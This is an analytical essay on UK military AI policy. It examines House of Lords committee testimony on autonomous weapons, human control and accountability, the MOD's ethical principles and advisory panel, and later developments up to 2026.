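The committee shared the worry about interference. In recommendation 15, it found that not enough was being done to protect British systems, and told the Government to make them as resilient as possible. The Ministry of Defence replied that "significant work is underway" but did not name any specific measures. Neither the recommendation nor the reply mentions adversarial training or a monitored copy.

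### People who defer to the machine

A human in charge offers little protection if they simply accept what the machine suggests. Researchers call this tendency automation bias, and Taddeo called it "tech bias". She thought it especially dangerous under stress, and asked for training and for internal rules assuring people that they could disagree with the machine.

Blanchard was more confident about existing practice. He could not imagine armed forces using intelligence from AI to deploy an autonomous weapon without first checking that intelligence, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong. Lord Lisvane said this seemed to assume a rather relaxed timetable.

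Events in Iran have supported Lord Lisvane. An American strike hit a school in Minab, allegedly because the data were out of date. According to Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target and human oversight did not catch the error. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in days, a task that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. They may have missed the error more because of haste than deference to a computer, but the two are hard to separate, since people with no time to check the output have little choice but to trust it.

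Recommendation 12, which was close to Taddeo's advice, was to train operators so that they had enough technical knowledge and confidence to override a system. The Ministry of Defence agreed, adding only that operators do not need to know as much as software engineers, and said it was exploring a licence for military AI operators with regular re-certification. It did not offer the assurance Taddeo had wanted for people who disagree. Training also would not have given more time to the staff who approved those thousand targets.

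### The submarine, the city and 99.9 per cent

Lord Houghton thought that much of this was already under control. He divided military AI into systems that inform a decision, systems that make it and systems that carry it out. He was most concerned about a weapon that does all three, but pointed out that ships already defend themselves in this way. He argued that whoever authorises such a system remains legally responsible, and that targeting directives and rules of engagement already regulate the battlefield heavily.

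Taddeo replied that the risk depends on the setting. In submarine warfare, a fully autonomous weapon might carry little risk of indiscriminate harm, because few things can interfere with it. Cities and streets, like those where the war in Ukraine was being fought, contain many more variables. Blanchard said that an autonomous submarine that finds something "big, metal and beeping" on the seabed can be fairly sure what it is. The Ministry of Defence later drew the same contrast, writing that a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment". The risk depends on how many innocent things a weapon could mistake for its target, so an empty desert might be safer than a busy strait.

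Lord Houghton then suggested that external boards could approve a weapon once repeated tests had shown it to be 99.9 per cent reliable. Commanders in the field would then not have to make a judgement they have no time for. Taddeo agreed in principle, but said nobody yet had the criteria for such a decision. She also thought officers would still need to understand what they were using.

His figure shows why the criteria are difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon fails no more than once in a thousand uses, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a single failure. Those trials would also have to resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used, since a perfect record at sea is very weak evidence of how it would perform in a city. Taddeo advised working with engineers to turn words such as "transparency" into measurable requirements, each with a threshold.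 Her advice was probably her most practical suggestion, although she did not propose any numbers herself. She accepted that there would be trade-offs, because a more transparent system may be less effective.

Another problem is that a weapon can change after it is tested. Lord Houghton had in mind Article 36 reviews, which are legal checks, and Blanchard explained that an upgrade can give an AI weapon abilities that its reviewers never saw. The US Department of Defense requires a new review after a "substantial" change but, he said, does not define the word. He added that passing a review shows only that a weapon is not inherently unlawful. Whether a particular use is lawful depends on the circumstances.

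In recommendation 22 the committee asked the Government to show Parliament that it had an effective system for reviewing weapons that keep learning, including thresholds for a new review. The Ministry of Defence answered that a fresh review "would be appropriate" if an update brought "material changes". This leaves the threshold unclear, because the answer does not define "material". The test also works badly for a weapon that learns a little every day, since each day's change may be too small to count as material. The ministry accepted that its reviews would have to adapt to learning systems, and pointed to the private briefings it had given the committee.

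### Does control make anyone accountable?

The committee held that accountability cannot pass to a machine (conclusion 23). It therefore recommended building meaningful human control into every AI-enabled AWS that Britain deploys, "so that human accountability can clearly be assigned" (recommendation 24). It also asked for human control at every stage from design to deployment, especially in selecting and attacking targets (recommendation 11), and asked the Government to demonstrate that there would be enough human control to comply with IHL (recommendation 21).

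The Ministry of Defence entirely agreed about accountability. It said that it was already committed to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", but involvement is different from control. An official who approves a weapon's training data two years before a strike is involved in the strike but has no control over it. Coyle had objected to the word "involvement" for a similar reason. The committee also blurred the difference when it wrote in conclusion 20 that the Government acknowledged the need for "context-appropriate" human *control*.

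With the right kind of control, an officer can be accountable for a weapon even if nobody can predict its every move. In conclusion 10 the committee listed what matters for control, including the operator's training, how transparent the system is, and where, when and for how long it operates. An officer who sends a weapon into an empty stretch of sea for an hour may not know what course it will take, but does know roughly what could happen and can fairly be held responsible for it. If the officer sends it into a city, it may do something nobody had warned of.

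As Lord Houghton said, the law might still find the officer responsible in the second case. Taddeo questioned whether that would be fair, since the officer would have to answer for a weapon without controlling or understanding it. The ministry relied on clear duties and the chain of command in its reply. These will nearly always identify someone to hold responsible, but only in the nominal sense that she and Blanchard had rejected. The committee's remedy therefore works only where control limits what the weapon can do. Where it does not, it is fairer to hold responsible whoever approved the weapon for that setting. This also follows from Lord Houghton's proposal, because a board that relieves commanders of the judgement should answer for it.

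### British policy in 2026

The 2022 policy, which promises context-appropriate human involvement, appears to be still in force. In 2024 Britain assured the UN, as Minto had assured the Lords, that it does not have fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

The Financial Times reported around the end of May 2026 that defence ministers were re-examining whether humans must always choose targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, speaking as armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He insisted this was consistent with existing policy.

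Carns had a point, because British policy never clearly required a person to choose each target. Britain's 2024 statement defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. If officials decide that setting limits beforehand is appropriate involvement in a given context, then a weapon that picks its own targets within those limits is not fully autonomous, and Britain can use it. Ministers could therefore go a long way towards what Carns described without changing the policy. He said that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them.

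Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a little harsh, since the Ministry of Defence has listed the factors it weighs, such as the physical environment and the nature of the threat. But it has set no minimum level of human involvement, so outsiders cannot tell when it has broken its promise.

The Government began a review of the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister and Wes Streeting has become Defence Secretary. No new policy on human control is known to have followed. Cole and Wilkinson report that the Defence Investment Plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, and that an agreement signed in August lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian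 battlefield data. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI.

Much current work concerns software that helps people choose targets. The Digital Targeting Web is a British project to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces so that they can find and attack targets faster, as RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* explains. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that speeding up these decisions "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability". A person using such a system could approve every strike without having time to question any of them.

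## Ethical principles and who should apply them

Software that helps people choose targets comes under the same ethical principles as the weapons themselves. The MOD published five principles in June 2022, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It meant them to cover every use of AI "from the back office to the battlefield", in the words of the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), a blog post by the government unit that worked on them with the department. In summary, they are:

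1. Human-centricity: the MOD must assess how a system will affect people, for good or ill, throughout its life.
2. Responsibility: particular people must be clearly responsible for a system and its outcomes, with defined means of controlling it.
3. Understanding: the relevant people must understand the system and its outputs appropriately.
4. Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must actively reduce the risk of unintended bias or harm, including when a system learns or moves to a new use.
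5. Reliability: a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

These principles leave a lot open, such as who the relevant people are and how much understanding is appropriate, though hardly anyone would object to them. In the House of Lords transcript, the Bishop of Coventry asked Taddeo whether she saw any sign of the principles reaching practice. She replied that there was real interest and effort, but that the task was delicate because such principles "resemble constitutional principles". A constitution may protect both free speech and privacy without settling what a newspaper may print about a politician's health, so somebody has to weigh one against the other. Taddeo feared that practitioners, left to themselves, would turn the MOD ethical principles into "simple operational measures" and miss the need to balance them and to think about what each is for in a particular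 setting.

### Transparency against effectiveness

Taddeo had earlier mentioned one such conflict to Lord Houghton, saying that making a machine transparent sometimes makes it less effective. She did not work through an example, but it is easy to construct one.

Suppose an army can choose between two programs that distinguish missile launchers from civilian lorries. Both find launchers equally well. The first follows rules that an operator can read, and wrongly flags 40 of every 1,000 civilian lorries. The second is a neural network that nobody can explain, and wrongly flags 10. The network seems better for reliability and harm mitigation, but the first program is easier to understand.

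If operators have an hour to check each result, they might see why the readable program went wrong and catch 35 of its 40 mistakes, leaving five. The network doesn't show the reasons for its results, so they might catch only two of its 10 mistakes, leaving eight, which makes the readable program safer. If they have ten seconds, they will probably catch nothing, and the network is safer because it makes 10 mistakes rather than 40. Requiring every system to be explainable would therefore mean choosing the worse program when time is short, and banning any system that wrongly flags more than 2 per cent of civilian lorries would mean choosing the worse one when there is plenty of time.

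The example supports Taddeo's warning, but numerical tests can still be useful, and she had asked for them in her answer to Lord Houghton. The two requests are compatible if someone first decides how to weigh the principles for a given use and engineers then set a threshold to match. She opposed setting a threshold without that reasoning.

Practitioners may be able to do this reasoning themselves. Commanders already apply a vague standard when they judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they do it with help from a lawyer but not a philosopher. However, they can draw on treaties, manuals, past cases and years of training. In 2023 the MOD ethical principles were ten months old and had no comparable guidance, so the case for outside help was strong at the start but should weaken as experience builds up.

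### Her method for applying principles

Taddeo, Blanchard and two colleagues had already proposed five principles in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (2021): justified and overridable uses, just and transparent systems and processes, human moral responsibility, meaningful human control, and reliable AI systems. These overlap heavily with the MOD's five. The main difference is the first, because the MOD's principles are mostly about how to build and run a system, and none directly addresses whether using AI for the job is justified at all.

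*From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (2024), which she wrote with Blanchard and Christopher Thomas, sets out a method for applying principles and illustrates it with the MOD's list. An independent ethics board, drawn from several professions and interests, would take three steps. It would first choose how finely to divide a system's life, from procurement to retirement. It would then interpret each principle to derive specific requirements for each stage. Finally, it would set criteria for balancing the principles against one another, given the system's purpose and setting. In the lorry example, the second step would produce requirements for explanations and for a low error rate, and the third would make the choice between them depend on how much time operators have.

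This appears to be the research she presented to the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel eight days before the Lords hearing. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) describe a talk on a methodology for interpreting AI ethics principles, commissioned by Dstl. In the discussion, Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, who runs a consultancy, pointed out that a system could meet the right safety requirements and still be used unethically. Taddeo made a similar point to the peers, saying that defence organisations tend to "flatten" ethics into security or safety measures. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, noted that there was not yet a clear direction and thought concrete case studies would help refine the method.

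Moyes's remark identifies the method's main weakness. The three steps establish who should balance the principles and when, but the board still has to find the right balance, and two competent boards could reach different answers about the lorries. Constitutional courts have the same problem, and they cope by publishing their reasons and following precedent. A board would need to do something similar for its decisions to guide anyone else.

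Taddeo's book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) extends the work from AWS to intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and treats all three as different kinds of use with different ethical problems. She had told the Lords that defence AI raises many ethical issues that are unrelated to autonomous weapons but just as severe.

### Lord Browne's questions about the panel

Lord Browne was suspicious of the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel. According to the 2022 policy paper, the panel advised on the safe and responsible use of AI but had taken no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety, which he thought was a contradiction. Taddeo disagreed. She said the MOD had set up the panel to advise on drafting the principles, and that keeping autonomous weapon systems off the agenda created a "safe space" in which one topic could not monopolise the debate. That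 is a reasonable way to begin, but it meant that two years after its first meeting the panel had still not discussed the weapons that worried the public most.

Lord Browne asked about the selection and interests of the panel's members, and why he could find nothing about what the panel had said. Taddeo thought these were very good questions for the MOD to address. She defended the mixture of officials, academics and industry, provided that it was balanced and discussion was free, because a panel that deals with conflicting but legitimate interests needs to represent them all. She agreed with him about the secrecy and said that the subject came up "whenever we meet".

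The Ministry of Defence's terms of reference for the panel, which were not public at the time, answer some of this. Membership was by invitation only. Members had to disclose any conflict of interest before taking part, and the Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, would decide whether it disqualified them. The ministry would publish these conflicts but not the minutes. Outside members could speak about defence AI in general terms but could not reveal what the panel had discussed. That rule may explain why Taddeo told the peers nothing about her presentation the week before. When Lord Lisvane reminded the witnesses that parliamentary privilege protected them, she replied that she hoped not to use it.

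Six of the 15 panel members listed by the Ministry of Defence (2024), including the chair, were its own officials and officers. The outside members included Moyes and an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, so the panel was not made up only of the department's allies. The list gives each person's post but no declarations of interest. It shows that Taddeo was a Dstl ethics fellow, but not which other academics had MOD money, which was what Lord Browne had asked.

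### Advice, translation and a veto

Taddeo distinguished three jobs. The first is to advise on drafts, which was all the panel had done so far, and her own comments had often been about wording. The second is to turn the principles into criteria that people can apply in practice. The third is to check whether the MOD keeps to them, with "a stick, so to speak, that can veto or review operations". She wanted boards for the second and third jobs, and high standards of transparency for all three.

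She was less clear about whether the existing panel could take on the extra work. She first told Lord Browne that other boards should do it, not the panel. Shortly afterwards she told the Bishop of Coventry that she would welcome a board "whether it is the ethics advisory panel or another panel", as long as it had a different remit. Separate bodies seem better, because people who wrote the criteria are badly placed to judge whether the criteria work, and a panel chaired by a senior MOD official could hardly veto the MOD.

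The MOD's panel had already considered in October 2021 whether an independent board should assure the department's AI, according to Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023), which draws on papers the group obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. At a meeting in July 2022, one panel member argued that "principles couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK answered that principles which never obstruct unethical conduct are pointless. The group is right, and a veto is the most straightforward way to make principles obstruct such conduct.

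Taddeo did not explain what the board would veto, and her word "operations" is the most difficult part of the proposal. A board of outside experts could not approve individual strikes in time, and it would need secret intelligence to try. There is also a democratic objection to letting the board stop a lawful operation, because ministers answer to Parliament for military action and the board would not. These objections are much weaker if the veto applies earlier, when the MOD spends months deciding whether to buy a system or approve it for a particular setting. The MOD already accepts something similar in research, where scientists need a favourable opinion from its research ethics committee before they start a study on human participants.

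Lord Browne offered a milder version when he asked whether an independent and transparent body should review how the MOD applied the principles and report publicly. Taddeo and Blanchard both said yes. This body could not stop anything by itself, but it would give Parliament the information to object, and ministers would find it much harder to refuse than one with a veto.

### The White Paper and voluntary rules

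In the last minutes of the hearing, Lord Sarfraz asked about the Government's White Paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed five principles for AI across the economy and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, at first with no new legal duty to do so.

Taddeo liked the division by field, since different uses bring different risks. She objected to what she saw as the paper's underlying logic, that regulation hinders innovation. She thought a lack of regulation leads to breaches of rights, and that the resulting scandals lower public trust in AI still further. Blanchard had made a related point, that a car needs brakes to be driven well. Neither showed that this happens in defence, but the committee later found some evidence that it does. It concluded that ethical concerns, along with low pay, were putting people off working on AI for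 the MOD (conclusion 30). If the MOD cannot recruit engineers, it will innovate slowly even with few rules.

Her other objection was to non-statutory measures, meaning guidance without the force of law. She thought these useful for encouraging people to do more than the law requires, but said that for weapons "we do not have legal compliance set yet". This is overstated, because IHL and Article 36 reviews already apply to these weapons. Her claim is easier to defend if she meant that no law deals specifically with autonomy. The White Paper's method also suits defence poorly because it depends on regulators who are independent of the people they regulate. The nearest equivalent for weapons, the Defence Safety Authority, is part of the MOD.

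The same criticism applies to the MOD ethical principles, though Taddeo did not say so. They are departmental policy, so the department can rewrite them. Her comparison with a constitution fails on this point, because a government cannot normally change a constitution by issuing a new policy paper.

### What the committee recommended

The committee agreed with Taddeo that principles were not enough. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony*, it found that the MOD's aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality". In Recommendation 26, the committee asked the Government to state explicitly how it would implement domestically both the five principles and the draft articles it had submitted to the UN expert group. In Recommendation 27, it asked for plans to lead in setting responsible standards for every stage of an AWS's life, with reference to the same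 principles. Neither recommendation included a proposal for a body to translate the principles into practice.

The Government had asserted that transparency and challenge were central to its approach. In Recommendation 32, the committee said it had "not found this yet to be the case" and asked the MOD to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, as well as an annual transparency report. Recommendation 33 asked the Government to expand the panel's remit immediately to cover the ethics of AI in AWS and to review how the principles were applied in armed conflict.

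In Recommendation 33, the committee thus proposed giving at least the reviewing part of Taddeo's third job to the body she had first said should not do it. This would widen the panel's remit without giving it more power. The committee may have thought that ministers would accept nothing stronger, and a wider remit was certainly easier to accept than a veto.

The Ministry of Defence replied that it "entirely" agreed with recommendations 26 and 27, and promised to publish a policy on dependable AI soon. It accepted that it had more to do on openness, and promised to publish the minutes of the panel's first six meetings, its terms and its membership. It said the panel's terms, which cover "the full span of principles, policies and frameworks" for ethical AI, already included both of the committee's proposed additions to the panel's remit.

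That answer is only partly convincing. The phrase seems wide enough to include policy on AWS, but reviewing what happens in an armed conflict is a different task from reviewing policies and frameworks. And if the panel's terms had covered AWS since 2021, something other than its remit had kept the subject off the agenda. The chair convened the meetings and MOD officials supplied the papers, so the department largely decided what the panel discussed. Rewriting the terms would not have changed this, whereas an independent board could choose its own subjects. The Government came closest to Taddeo's proposal when it said it was considering how far "an independent expert function" could look at sensitive uses of AI.

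### More openness, and a new rulebook

As promised, the Ministry of Defence has published the panel's terms, membership and minutes on a web page, though the page does not mention the agendas or the annual report that the committee also wanted. The published terms still state that the minutes will not be published. Officials removed much of the April 2023 minutes before release, including most of Taddeo's presentation and everything she said in the discussion afterwards. Lord Browne can now find out when the panel met and roughly what it discussed, but not what she advised on the question he had put to her.

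The promised policy came out in November 2024, nine months after the reply. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is a Joint Service Publication, so its rules apply across the MOD and the armed forces. Teams must assess and manage the ethical risks of a system throughout its life, and the main defence organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This was progress, because the principles now came with duties and named people to carry them out. But those officers work inside the organisations whose projects they oversee. Practitioners did not do the work entirely alone, since the panel had commented on draft policy. However, the MOD kept the job of translating the principles into practice for itself and created no outside board to share it.

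The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that, at the time of the panel's eleventh meeting on 3 December 2025, the MOD was planning to update its policy on responsible AI and wanted suggestions. Members proposed case studies to show how teams had applied the principles, since each case raises different trade-offs. They also thought the case studies could show who makes decisions besides the Responsible AI Senior Officers. Moyes had asked for concrete cases more than two and a half years earlier.

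Blanchard, the guest speaker, presented his research on AI that supports targeting decisions. He argued that a false output does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. In the earlier policy discussion, members had also wanted ways for people to disagree with the machine. Taddeo had recommended this to the Lords in 2023. She was at the meeting and may well have made the point again, but the minutes do not record which member said what. Lord Browne had said that he was less interested in who gave the advice than in what it was.

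Members also wanted to meet more often. The panel had last met in February, and its terms allowed at most one meeting a quarter. If every meeting lasted two hours, the MOD had heard about 22 hours of discussion from the panel in nearly five years, too little for even a board with a veto to achieve much.

### The panel's successor

In June 2026 the Government announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which is meant to get AI tools to the armed forces faster. It reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, and has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. In the same announcement, the Government promised a new AI Expert Advisory Group of technical, frontier, ethical and operational delivery experts, "building on the foundations" of the AI Ethics Advisory Panel.

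Drone Wars UK reported that the MOD had replaced the panel with the new group, though the announcement does not say whether the panel will continue. It commented that experts were apparently "being preferred to ethics". This is a little unfair, since the new group is supposed to include ethicists and the old panel always had engineers and officers on it. But ethics has gone from the title and is now one of four specialisms, and the group was announced alongside a taskforce whose purpose is speed.

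The MOD does not appear to have published the group's membership, so it is unclear whether Taddeo is a member. The announcement mentions no power to review or veto the taskforce's projects.
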